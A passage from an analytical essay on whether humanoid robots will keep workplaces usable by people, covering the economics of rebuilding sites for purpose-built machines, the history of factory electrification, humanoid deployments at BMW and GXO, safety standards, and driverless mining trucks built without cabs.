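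High volume can justify rebuilding even a fairly new site. Amazon plans to copy the robot-heavy design of its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, at around 40 other sites by the end of 2027. Notebookcheck reports that Amazon is converting some buildings only a few years old, including one at Stone Mountain, Georgia. That site has roughly 4,000 workers. Amazon expects it to handle 10 per cent more items with up to 1,200 fewer people after the conversion, according to *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, though the company says the final number may change.

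If Amazon does cut 1,200 jobs, the remaining 2,800 workers will each account for an average of 57 per cent more items than before. People will still be able to enter the building and work in it, but if the robots stopped, those 2,800 workers would have to handle more items than 4,000 do now, in a layout designed around the robots. People would therefore be unable to run the site at a useful rate without robots well before the last human workstation was removed.

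This pattern complicates the preservation argument, because rebuilding pays first in large warehouses, ports and food plants, which many other people depend on. A city might keep thousands of small kitchens that any cook could run, but their ingredients might come from a few warehouses that people could not run by hand at close to the normal rate.

Some work can also be moved out of awkward places. Building sites are cramped and each one is different, which should favour a machine that can climb ladders and use hand tools. But Key describes a British start-up, Automated Architecture, whose mobile micro-factory uses one large robotic arm to make floors, walls and roofs close to the final site. People then assemble the timber panels. This moves much of the work into a small space laid out for a machine, without rebuilding the building site. Key suggests that drones could do something similar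 for roofs, which they already survey and might one day repair.

### New sites, better robots and cheaper engineering

The threshold of one million units is sensitive to the assumptions. Each case below changes only the figures shown and uses the parcel warehouse figures for the rest.

| Case | Changed figures | Threshold, units a year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing warehouse | None | 1,000,000 |
| New site | R = $0.3 million | 200,000 |
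| Better general-purpose robot | g = $0.30 | 3,000,000 |
| Better purpose-built machine | s = $0.10 | 750,000 |
| Cheaper engineering | R = $0.5 million | About 333,000 |
| Product likely to change soon | A = 2 | 2,500,000 |
| Better robot, better machine and cheaper engineering | g = $0.30, s = $0.10, R = $0.5 million | 500,000 |

On a new site, R is only the extra cost of a machine layout over a human one, because the owner has to pay for a building anyway. R could be negative if the machines need less floor space, lighting and heating than people do. Purpose-built machines are then the better choice at any volume, as long as s is lower than g. Key mentions the British grocery company Ocado, whose robots roll across a grid to pick and pack orders in centres built for them. An existing supermarket would have to tear out its aisles to use the same system.

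The argument that humanoid robots will keep workplaces operable by people seems stronger for existing sites than for new ones. The number of robots in today's buildings is therefore weak evidence of what owners will build next.

Better general-purpose robots weaken the case for rebuilding. If g falls from 50 to 30 cents, the threshold triples, and if g falls all the way to s, no volume justifies rebuilding. But a human workstation limits what any robot can do there. The bench is a certain height, the aisle has to be wide enough for a body, and items arrive at a pace that suits two hands. Moulin imagines a humanoid that is as fast and agile as a worker, and cheaper, then asks how its owner would improve performance further. The owner would then have to change the workplace.

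The technology that lowers g will often lower s as well. Moulin notes that motors and sensors developed for specialised robots often end up in humanoids. An AI model that can recognise a crumpled parcel should be as useful to a fixed arm as to a humanoid. If g and s both halved, the gap would shrink to 15 cents and the threshold would double to two million. If R halved too, the threshold would go back to one million. Whether cheaper robots favour rebuilding therefore depends on which of the three costs falls fastest.

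AI might lower R by designing the layout, writing the control programs and testing them in simulation before construction begins. But concrete would still need time to set, and the warehouse would still lose trade while it was closed. Suppose engineering makes up half of the $1.5 million and AI cuts that half by 80%. R then falls by only 40%, to $900,000, and the threshold falls to 600,000 units. Humanoids and other general-purpose robots could lower R further by doing some of the construction and installation. R could fall much further in software, where no physical construction is needed and AI agents can already build some interfaces for themselves.

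The owner's calculation leaves out the insurance value of a human layout, which people can use if the machines fail. If the warehouse's owner valued this insurance at $500,000, the threshold for rebuilding would rise from 1 million to about 1.33 million units. Owners have a reason to count their own losses from a long stoppage, but much less reason to count those of customers who would go without food or medicine, so they will tend to rebuild sooner than those customers might wish.

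### The dispute over humanoids

RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological change, expects humanoids to lead for at least the next decade. Its *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026) argues, as Jensen Huang does, that humanoids fit existing buildings, whereas R is high for specialised robots, and that humanoids can learn from recordings of people, which should lower g. It adds that a software update can switch the same robot from factory work to kitchen work, which should lower g further. RethinkX also expects people to find a human-shaped helper less unsettling to work beside than a crab-like one. This may well be true in a home, but it matters little in a warehouse with few people.

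RethinkX accepts that a robot on wheels may already be cheaper in a flat, single-storey warehouse. It also expects that specialisation "may start to make sense again" once robots are plentiful and AI is mature, so its forecast only weakly supports the preservation argument. Buildings last much longer than a decade, and an owner planning a factory now will have to consider what comes after.

The same article compares people today to working horses when the car arrived. The comparison doesn't help the case for humanoids, because a car is a purpose-built machine that looks nothing like a horse, and people built roads, petrol stations and motels for it as it spread.

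Moulin forecasts the opposite for the same decade, that purpose-built robots will dominate. Every joint, sensor and motor costs money, so a machine with only the parts it needs for one task will be cheaper. Moulin's price range for humanoids, $50,000 to $250,000, dates from May 2025, and Unitree's G1 has since sold for well below it. But a robot with a low purchase price can still be an expensive way to move a parcel if it is slow or needs a lot of supervision.

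Moulin and RethinkX agree on more than their titles suggest. Moulin thinks humanoids could make sense in homes and other places with varied tasks and uneven ground, and expects their prices to drop dramatically over the next decade. RethinkX concedes that wheeled robots are the better choice in a flat warehouse. They disagree about how much of the world's work resembles work in a flat warehouse, and how quickly g will fall. Settling this would require unit costs for the same task done both ways, and neither provides them.

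Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, is betting on specialised machines. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he promises that a new company, Atoms, will make "specialized robots with productive jobs". Atoms works in food, mining and transport, where a company can repeat the same task many times, so its choice fits the break-even rule. Dina (2026), in *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too*, reports that the venture capital firm a16z led the funding. In a post announcing the investment, *Travis is Back*, Horowitz and Danco (2026) argue that specialised robots are "far better suited" than humanoids to most jobs of making, moving and storing things. Ben Horowitz is joining the company's board, so he is not a neutral judge. The $1.7 billion shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show what the robots will cost to run.

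Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more basic doubts about humanoids. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, he said that robots could outrun people over a half marathon but still couldn't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables. Many jobs depend on skilled hands, so for those jobs the formula has no value for g yet. The owner has to choose between a purpose-built machine and a person, and high volume again favours the machine. Goldberg also has a commercial interest, since 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as cofounder and chief scientist of Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics.

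Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, has moved closer to the humanoid side. Key reports that in 2023 Clark linked real economic growth from AI to robots that people don't have to design the world around. In 2025, after reading about an Amazon system for stowing items, Clark noted that the best automation still came from highly specific hardware and carefully structured tasks. Clark now expects two-legged robots to begin useful work alongside human tradespeople by April 2028. Key thinks they may arrive soon because they are a stopgap on the way to a different method of making things.

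Matvey Boguslavskiy, a hardware researcher who directs the Society of Technological Advancement, told Key that the future economy would have robots of many shapes doing many different things. Key concludes that if arms, vehicles or four-legged robots prove vastly more efficient than people, the incentive will justify a redesign. This is right for high volumes. In the parcel warehouse, purpose-built machinery cuts the cost of each parcel by 60 per cent, but a site that handles only 200,000 parcels a year still shouldn't buy it.

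### What happened when factories got electric motors

The best-known historical comparison comes from the economic historian Paul David. According to History News Network, his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* used the electric dynamo, a kind of generator, to help economists think about information technology. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made business more efficient, in large part because of how factories were laid out.

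Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a typical steam-powered factory. One engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran down from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceiling. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working.

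Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s, some owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. The last step was to give every machine its own motor and remove the shafts. This arrangement became the most common only in the late 1910s and the 1920s, more than 30 years after the first factory motors.

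Electric motors spread faster than the new factory layouts. Electricity provided less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Many of the motors in 1909 turned shafts, so somebody who looked only at the motors might have concluded that electricity would preserve the old factory layout. Humanoids at human workstations could similarly mislead us into thinking that workplaces will keep their current layouts.

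Devine found that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, whereas the owner of a new plant could design it around the new motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, similarly argue that the change was slow before the 1920s largely because replacing plants that still worked was unprofitable. In the break-even rule, R was too high at old sites and much lower at new ones. Some old factories never made the change, including a shoe factory in Maine that used a motor to turn its line shafts until 1962.

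The history also suggests that owners may underestimate the gains from rebuilding. Early salesmen promised savings on coal, but fuel or purchased power usually made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. The larger gains came from the layout. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move heavy pieces. Devine cites a 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports, in which output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. An owner today who compares only the hourly costs of a humanoid and a purpose-built machine could likewise miss the gains from a new layout.

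Several things besides layout affected the pace of electrification. Tool makers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products. David and Wright also point to cheaper power from large utilities, a favourable climate for investment in the 1920s, and industrial wages that were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, after 1920 than ten years before. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that North Carolina factories were more likely to electrify between 1905 and 1926 if they were near hydropower plants or belonged to incorporated firms, which suggests that access to power and capital mattered. Because the 30-year delay had so many causes, we can't take it as a forecast for robots. AI might also shorten the delay by doing some of the redesign, which electric motors could not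 do.

A new technology doesn't always lead to a new layout, either. Devine notes that in the earlier switch from water power to steam, factories kept the same system of shafts and belts, because a steam engine turned a shaft much as a water wheel did. Electricity allowed a new layout because a small motor could go wherever the work was. A humanoid is like the steam engine in this respect, since its makers design it to fit the place of the worker it replaces. But the AI, motors and sensors inside it also work in machines of other shapes, and those machines give owners a reason to change the layout.

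The comparison is weakest on whether people could take the work back. The old factory layout was designed around the steam engine, and removing it mostly helped the workers. Rooms became cleaner and brighter, and operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to shift a belt. People still ran the machines, so factory owners had good reason to keep the controls within workers' reach.

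## What humanoid robots do in workplaces today

By late 2026, a small number of factories and warehouses used humanoids, almost always for simple lifting and carrying. These deployments are still a fair test of the first two premises of the preservation argument, because each owner could have bought a different machine and because we can check whether the robots used workstations built for people. Most of the figures come from companies that sell humanoids, so the source of each one matters.

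### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented case is at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure AI's humanoid robot, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal in the body shop in 2025. Workers normally do this job, taking parts from racks or bins and placing them on a welding fixture, which holds them while robot arms weld them. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

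Very few robots did this work. BMW told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and that until March 2025 it practised outside production hours. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had announced in February that a "fleet" was already performing "end-to-end operations". The Miami Herald later reported a total of two robots. BMW Group (2026) calls the project a pilot. Fortune reported that neither company had disclosed the financial terms.

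Figure set a target of 84 seconds per cycle, including 37 seconds to load three parts. It also wanted the robot to place more than 99 per cent of loads correctly and to get through a shift without human help. Figure did not publish the results, but its totals allow a rough check. At three parts per car, each car took one cycle, and 30,000 cars in 1,250 hours is one car every 150 seconds. That is much slower than the target, though the robot may have spent some of that time waiting for the line. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so roughly half of the 11-month deployment must have been spent on testing and practice.

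In June 2026 BMW announced a new trial with the next model, Figure 03. The robot takes unsorted components out of large containers, puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, and pulls the trolley to a collection point. An automated vehicle then takes the parts to the people who install them. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes this as a test and reports that BMW gave no target number of robots. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told reporters that the robots are "still slower than humans" but advancing fast, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

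A slow robot can still be worth having. Working at half a person's speed for 20 hours a day, it would do as much as a person does in ten hours. Slow robots are better suited to sorting, which can run ahead of the assembly line, than to loading a fixture that needs new parts every minute or two. They also make it easier for people to take over, since one worker could replace each robot without holding up the factory. One worker will no longer be enough if robots become much faster than people.

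### Digit's paid work

Agility's robot Digit is the clearest example of paid, continuing work. The logistics company GXO has used it since June 2024 at a Georgia warehouse that ships Spanx clothing, under a multi-year rental contract. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* says that Digit moves totes (reusable plastic boxes) between wheeled robots and conveyors there, and lists the warehouse as the only Digit site with verified heavy use. In June 2026, Agility told GeekWire that the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre were also using Digit. Amazon had completed several pilots, and Agility hoped to work with it again once the next model was ready.

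Agility Robotics' Digit robots had worked a total of more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, and the company had sales of $1.8 million in 2025, according to its filing with the US financial regulator (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit v5, for about $102,000 a year. At that price, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year. Older contracts may have had different prices, and some of the sales may not have been rentals, so this is only a rough guide to the fleet's size.

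That is far fewer than Agility expected. In 2024 the company planned to roll out hundreds of Digits and then thousands the following year, according to Fortune (2024). It now plans about 800 Digit v5 robots in 2027 and up to 25,000 by 2035. A customer Agility has not named has ordered 1,000 over three years, on the condition that Agility meets certain milestones. Filling that order would substantially increase the number of Digits in use, but the shortfall against the 2024 plan is a reason not to count those robots until they are delivered.

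These reports give Digit's hours but not its speed, so we can't tell how many workers it replaces. At its rental price, Digit costs about $14 an hour if it works 20 hours a day all year, the most that Agility advertises. If it works at half a person's speed, it costs $28 to do what a person does in an hour. If it runs only 40 hours a week, it costs about $49 an hour before any adjustment for speed. At these prices Digit makes most sense in busy warehouses that run day and night, but by the break-even rule, purpose-built machinery also pays off soonest there.

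### Plans at Hyundai and Tesla

Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas. In August 2026 Hyundai was still planning Atlas's first factory job, arranging components in sequence for people to install, so there was no working Atlas fleet whose size or speed could be measured. Mercedes-Benz was testing robots from the American company Apptronik for similar work.

Hyundai's factory near Savannah, Georgia, which began producing cars in 2024, uses robots of other shapes. The Star describes autonomous carts that have largely replaced forklifts, four-legged robots that look for flaws under car bodies, and flat wheeled robots the size of a queen bed. The flat robots slide under finished cars, lift them and carry them to the testing stations. In most car factories, a worker drives the car there. Hyundai chose a machine that uses neither the driver's seat nor the steering wheel. The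 second premise would lead us to expect a humanoid that drives the car instead, which is possible in principle. People could still take back the job at any time, because the cars have steering wheels for their buyers.

Tesla's Optimus has served drinks at company events and worked at Tesla's diner in Los Angeles. Tesla says it has begun producing the robot on a former car line in Fremont, California (Alexander, 2026, *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*). The company plans to use Optimus in its own factories and to sell it. Starting production isn't evidence that Optimus can do a factory job at a worker's pace, or that customers will pay for it.

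The first premise has little support so far, because humanoids do very little of the world's automated work. Alexander observes that the automation now changing company payrolls "rolls on wheels, swings on arms, or runs as software". Ben Armstrong, director of MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that simpler machines could often sort parts, and called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Armstrong also said that deploying a robot in China costs a fraction of what it does in the United States, which banned imports of Chinese humanoids in July 2026. American factories may therefore be a poor guide to what humanoids can do at the lowest prices.

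### What the robots did to their workstations

Carmakers expect humanoids to do people's tasks without changes to the factory. Their deployments come fairly close to this, at least for the equipment the robots handle.

| Deployment | What the robot works with | What the site provides for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 in BMW's body shop | Parts racks and a welding fixture of the kind workers load | No additions that BMW or Figure mentions |
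| Figure 03 in BMW's logistics hall | Delivery containers and a trolley on wheels | A charging station, and a second robot to take over during charging |
| Digit in warehouses | Totes, wheeled robots and conveyors | A work cell that people stay out of, and charging docks |

At BMW, a person could probably have taken over at either station the same day, after someone moved the robot. A worker loaded the welding fixture before the robot did. For the sorting job, Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* stresses that the robot has to adjust because carts, bins and parts don't always arrive in exactly the same position. A robot that can adjust doesn't need special containers or fixtures to hold everything in place, so the owner has one less reason to alter the station, though BMW's safety experts do review the clearances and spacing around the robots.

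Digit needs somewhat more equipment. Sacra, an investor-research site, describes charging docks and a kit of safety systems that can replace traditional fencing, and says installation takes hours or days. A person would have to stop the robot before entering the work cell, but could then lift totes onto the conveyor by hand. So these deployments are decent evidence for the second premise, though on a very small scale.

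These deployments are weaker evidence that the stations will last. In all three cases the robot fills a gap between other machines. Figure 02 stood between a parts rack and a group of welding robots. Figure 03 sorts parts for an automated vehicle, and in the Spanx warehouse Digit works between wheeled robots and a conveyor. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that even heavily automated warehouses still need someone to move goods. The gap exists because the owner automated both sides and left the work between them to a person. Someone designing a new warehouse could have the wheeled robots unload directly onto the conveyor, which would remove the station for humanoids and people alike.

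### Robots that can fall on people

An ordinary factory robot is an arm on a heavy base, and it stops in place when someone presses the emergency stop. A two-legged robot must keep adjusting its balance to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall. Digit is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 85 kilograms, enough to injure anyone it lands on.

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, explains why a falling humanoid can be more dangerous than a toppling dead weight. Human tendons store energy from one step and return it in the next, whereas today's humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful motors to recover their balance. When a stumbling robot recovers, its legs pass the extra energy into the ground over the next few steps, but if it falls, they may swing through the air at high speed and hit someone nearby. A robot with the same proportions but twice the height has eight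 times the mass, and therefore eight times the energy at the same speed. A child-sized robot that seems harmless at a trade fair is therefore little evidence that a full-size one is safe.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, though this is not an official limit. At that distance, a robot standing still needs about 28 square metres clear of people, and one walking down an aisle needs a clear strip six metres wide. Few workplaces have that much room to spare, so people may have to leave before a humanoid can work there, even if it fits through the doors and can reach the shelves.

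Brooks also concludes that if people must stay out of the robots' space anyway, the owner might as well build a special-purpose machine that works with the lights off. Keeping people and robots apart removes an everyday reason to keep the space comfortable and well lit, though it doesn't stop people from taking over after the robots have gone.

Better technology and rules could end this separation. In 2025 Johnson expected Digit to work side by side with people that year. In June 2026 Agility was still promising this for its next model, which it said would be the first "cooperatively safe humanoid". In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone writing on Agility's behalf had called 24 months a conservative timeline for leaving the work cell, and Brooks replied skeptically.

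Safety standards for humanoid robots are also unfinished. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, while the main standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation, and national standards bodies still had to vote on a later draft before ISO could publish the standard.

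Publishing ISO 25785-1 won't by itself allow humanoids to work outside their work cells. The standard covers the robot, and ISO plans a second part on how to install robots for a particular job. Both parts concern workplaces closed to the public. The draft of the first part also excludes hazards from nuclear sites and explosive atmospheres, so it will not cover some of the dangers at a site like Fukushima, where DARPA's original case for human-compatible robots was strongest.

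### Brooks on touch, and the replies

Carrying totes takes little dexterity. To do most manual jobs at existing workstations, humanoids will need much more dexterous hands, and Brooks doubts that today's training methods can produce that dexterity. When he wrote in September 2025, Figure and Tesla were training their robots mainly on video of people doing tasks. Video records where the fingers go but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With numb fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

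Advocates of learning from video point out that AI systems learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge collections of examples. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put each kind of data into a suitable form. For speech, they could use methods that telephone engineers had developed to compress a voice while keeping it understandable. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch, so there is no large collection of touch data for a robot to learn from. Brooks also suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas many robots learn to go straight from sensor readings to the next movement. He forecasts in the essay that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Brooks works at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast.

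The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned to light matches before she lost feeling in her fingers, whereas a robot could learn with different senses from the start. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay and suggested infrared, radio and ultrasonic sensors, among others. Brooks replied that the essay argued only against relying on ordinary cameras, not against any of those sensors, which makes the disagreement much narrower. Figure 03 already has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, so Figure has moved some way towards Brooks's position on hardware, though it rejects his pessimism about timelines.

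Better AI might make up for poor senses. Language models mastered language without experiencing the things that words refer to, which many people had thought impossible, and robots might likewise learn to use their hands from enough video. However, the internet supplied an enormous amount of text, and nothing similar exists for skilled handling. Mistakes are also more serious when a robot is holding a glass. Still, AI has improved a great deal since 2025, and OpenAI's general-purpose models have begun to control robots directly. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes Jensen Huang as saying in March 2025 that general-purpose humanoids were a few years away.

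The deployments at BMW and GXO can't settle this, because the robots there didn't have to find a key in a bag by feel or fasten a shirt button. Brooks's argument about cameras seems sound for that kind of work. The ten-year estimate is much less well supported, because it rests partly on how long robotics research has taken in the past, and AI may speed up that research.

### When a humanoid no longer looks human

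Brooks expects many "humanoids" within fifteen years, but thinks the word's meaning will change. He expects wheels to replace their feet first. Later, some will have one arm or three, with two-fingered grippers or suction cups instead of hands, and eyes in their palms or near the crotch. He predicts that people will still call them humanoids, just as they now say "flying car" for an electric helicopter that can't drive on a road.

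Some of the robots that carmakers are using or testing are only partly human in shape. BMW Group describes the AEON robots at its plant in Leipzig, Germany, as humanoid, although they roll on wheels and can swap their hands for grippers. DW reports that two of them are taking part in a pilot there. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs, and its chief product officer has said it is not clear that legs are useful in a car factory. Renault has a robot without a head, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

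Workstations would remain largely usable by people if humanoid robots had wheels instead of legs. A wheeled robot needs a flat floor and perhaps a ramp, and people can use both. It can work at an ordinary bench if its arms reach the right height. Its broad, stable base also makes it less likely to fall than a walking robot, so people may be able to work closer to it.

Extra abilities are a bigger threat. If a three-armed robot holds a panel with two arms and drives in screws with the third, the owner can remove the clamp that used to hold the panel, and a single worker can no longer do the job. A robot that sees in infrared doesn't need lamps, and one with a four-metre reach doesn't need shelves at human height. The robots would work without these changes, but each change might save a little money. A two-legged, human-shaped robot could lead to similar changes, since it doesn't need heating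 or a place to sit.

How the owner staffs the station therefore seems to matter more than the robot's shape. If people and robots take turns working there, the clamp and the lamps have to stay. They also have to stay if the robot often gets stuck and needs a person to finish the task, like the kitchen robot with two arms on a mobile base. A more reliable robot would give the owner less reason to keep them, whatever its shape.

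### Buildings that suit robots

Owners can also change the building to suit the robot. The designer Carla Diana uses the phrase "robot-readable world" for places that machines can easily understand and move through. IEEE Spectrum's *Remaking the World for Robots* describes Moxi, a one-handed wheeled robot that fetches supplies and laboratory results in hospitals. Moxi could not climb stairs or open some kinds of door, so its maker, Diligent Robotics, sent a person with it on test runs. The company hoped that hospitals would eventually change their door handles and organise supplies around ramps. Both changes would also help elderly and disabled people, as would Laurel Riek's proposal to spend money meant for robots on accessible buildings.

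Naver, a South Korean internet company, went further with 1784, its headquarters near Seoul, which it designed for robots as well as staff. Wheeled robots deliver parcels and coffee and have their own lift. This takes nothing from the staff, who have separate lifts and could fetch the coffee themselves. But Naver would have no use for an office without human workers, whereas a warehouse owner who no longer employs people on the upper floor has much less reason to pay for a separate lift for people.

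Some changes serve people and machines equally well. IEEE Spectrum mentions Google's plus codes, short codes that both can read for places without a street address. Other changes can help or hurt people, depending on the design. A door that opens when a robot sends it a radio signal is an improvement for everyone if it also keeps its handle. If the builder leaves the handle off to save money, a nurse with a full tray may like the door even better, but nobody can get through it when the network fails.

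## Vehicles and sites built with no place for an operator

Building a truck without a cab is like building a door without a handle, and it makes it much harder for a person to take over later. Cars without steering wheels are the familiar example, but mines offer better evidence because thousands of driverless haul trucks already work in them, and manufacturers make such trucks both with and without cabs. Mines also make it possible to examine separately whether machines work through human interfaces and whether manufacturers keep making those interfaces once machines do the work.

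### Komatsu's cabless truck and its 1,000th driverless one

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling driverless haulage systems in 2008. Komatsu (2016) announced a truck with no cab, the Innovative Autonomous Haulage Vehicle, and showed it at a trade fair. It was designed to carry 230 tonnes and spread the weight equally over its four wheels, full or empty. All four wheels drove and steered, so the truck could travel equally well in both directions and did not have to turn and reverse into position at the shovel that loads it, as an ordinary haul truck does. Komatsu expected it to help most on slippery ground and in cramped loading areas, and planned to sell it "in the near future".

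Komatsu does not appear to have sold any of its cabless trucks. OEM Off-Highway's *Technology News Tracker* reported some years after the launch that the company was still testing the design. A Mining Magazine article on Komatsu's later plans for autonomy described it as the company's weirdest driverless truck, "basically a tray on wheels". Komatsu's own figures are stronger evidence. In April 2026 the company commissioned its 1,000th autonomous "ultra-class" truck, the industry's term for the largest haul trucks. According to International Mining's *Komatsu commissions 1,000 autonomous ultra-class trucks* (2026), about 52 per cent of the thousand were 930Es, 24 per cent were 830Es and 24 per cent were 980Es. These three models, which all have cabs, add up to 100 per cent, so allowing for rounding, at most a handful of the trucks could be cabless.

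The 1,000th truck, at Nevada Gold Mines, was a 930E-5AT, which carries 290 tonnes. It almost certainly has a cab. Komatsu's *930E-5* product page lists an "automotive-style operator cab" for the base model. *No cab for Komatsu's self-driving truck* (Digger Blogger, 2016) contrasted the cabless truck with the autonomous 930E and 830E, which had cabs, and Digital Trends observed at the time that the driverless trucks then in use had cabs. Komatsu could have changed the design since, but it mentioned no change when it announced the 1,000th truck.

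So the design that succeeded kept its human interface. This only weakly supports the preservation argument, because the automation doesn't use that interface. It sends electronic commands to the steering, engine and brakes, and the seat stays empty. The cab is most likely there because Komatsu also sells the 930E to mines that employ drivers, and one model is cheaper to make than two. According to Mining Technology, only 4.2 per cent of the trucks, surface drills and underground loaders working in mines are autonomous. As long as most customers employ operators, driverless mines will get trucks with cabs too.

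Owners may also want the cab as insurance. In Mining Monthly's *Future of haulage*, a Caterpillar executive said in 2018 that customers had at first preferred to keep a cab "just in case", but had since asked to give it up for extra payload. This is rare direct evidence of how much owners value being able to fall back on a human operator. They wanted that option when it seemed free, but some changed their minds once they saw that the cab reduced the load they could sell.

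The executive expected the first cabless truck "soon", but Caterpillar's more recent plans still involve drivers. Caterpillar (2025) unveiled the 775, a 65-tonne quarry truck designed so that it could become autonomous later. It planned to introduce the truck in 2026 but had set no date for the autonomous system, so the first trucks will need cabs for their drivers.

### What a truck gains by losing its cab

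A cab needs a seat, windows, a ladder, railings, heating and air conditioning. Pitts argues that removing all this saves weight and space, and lets designers place the load and the batteries better. If it all weighs three tonnes on a very large truck, which is a guess, leaving it out would add about 1 per cent to a 290-tonne load. That would be a lot of ore over the truck's lifetime, but still a modest improvement.

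The published specifications show no gain in payload from removing the cab. Komatsu's cabless truck would have carried 230 tonnes out of a loaded weight of 416, or 55 per cent. Its 930E-5, which has a cab and the same engine power, carries 290 tonnes out of about 522, or 56 per cent. The cabless truck's four-wheel drive and steering may have added back the weight saved by removing the cab. The Chinese manufacturer SANY makes a more closely matched pair, the SKT145E and its cabless version, the SKT145Ei. Both are in the 90-tonne class and have an 801-kilowatt-hour battery.

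Driving in both directions is probably worth more. If a round trip takes 20 minutes and includes two turning manoeuvres of 30 seconds each, a truck that skips them finishes in 19 minutes and makes about 5 per cent more trips. These numbers are invented, and the gain would be smaller on a long haul road. A two-way truck could have a driving position at each end, as many trams do, but a second cab adds cost and weight. A driverless truck needs only some extra sensors.

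Sensor placement is also one of SANY's main reasons for dropping the cab. In International Mining's *SANY opens up on SKT145Ei cabless, autonomous & battery mining truck* (2026), Zhang Long of SANY explains that engineers converting an existing truck must fit sensors and controllers around a body designed for something else. Designing a new truck let SANY put them where they work best and where mechanics can reach them. It also made the truck shorter, which suits narrow mine roads. Zhang says that removing the cab was never the goal. If that is right, it weakens the preservation argument, because a manufacturer with nothing against human controls may still drop them as a by-product of better engineering.

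The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia switched to driverless trucks without cabs, and the stated reason was safety. Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks Launched* attributes half the mine's safety incidents before the switch to transport, and winter temperatures there can fall to −48.5°C. Liu Qiang, who manages the trucks, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that removing the cab takes people out of the driving environment completely. An empty cab protects people just as well, as long as it stays empty. Removing the cab guarantees that no manager will send someone out to drive in a blizzard, but it also rules out human drivers in an emergency.

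The performance figures for these trucks look good, but they don't show how much removing the cab contributed. Li Shuxue, chairman of the company that runs Yimin, said that each truck there moves 20 per cent more than one with a driver. Huanqiu also reports that moving a cubic metre of earth costs no more than paying an outside contractor. A larger Chinese truck, the AT150, uses 65 per cent less energy than a diesel truck of its size. The first two comparisons mix the effect of removing the cab with that of automation, and the third mostly reflects the electric motor. Mine owners would learn more from the cost per tonne of two driverless electric trucks on the same road, one with a cab and one without, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

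Electric, driverless trucks can keep their cabs. In *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe eight that work in a limestone quarry in Shanxi province, all with empty cabs.

### How many driverless trucks have no cab

The largest known cabless fleet is at Yimin, where 100 trucks began work in May 2025. Their owner calls the model Huaneng Ruichi, and International Mining lists what seems to be the same truck as the ZNK95, made by XCMG. Each carries 90 tonnes at up to 50 kilometres an hour and swaps its battery in six minutes.

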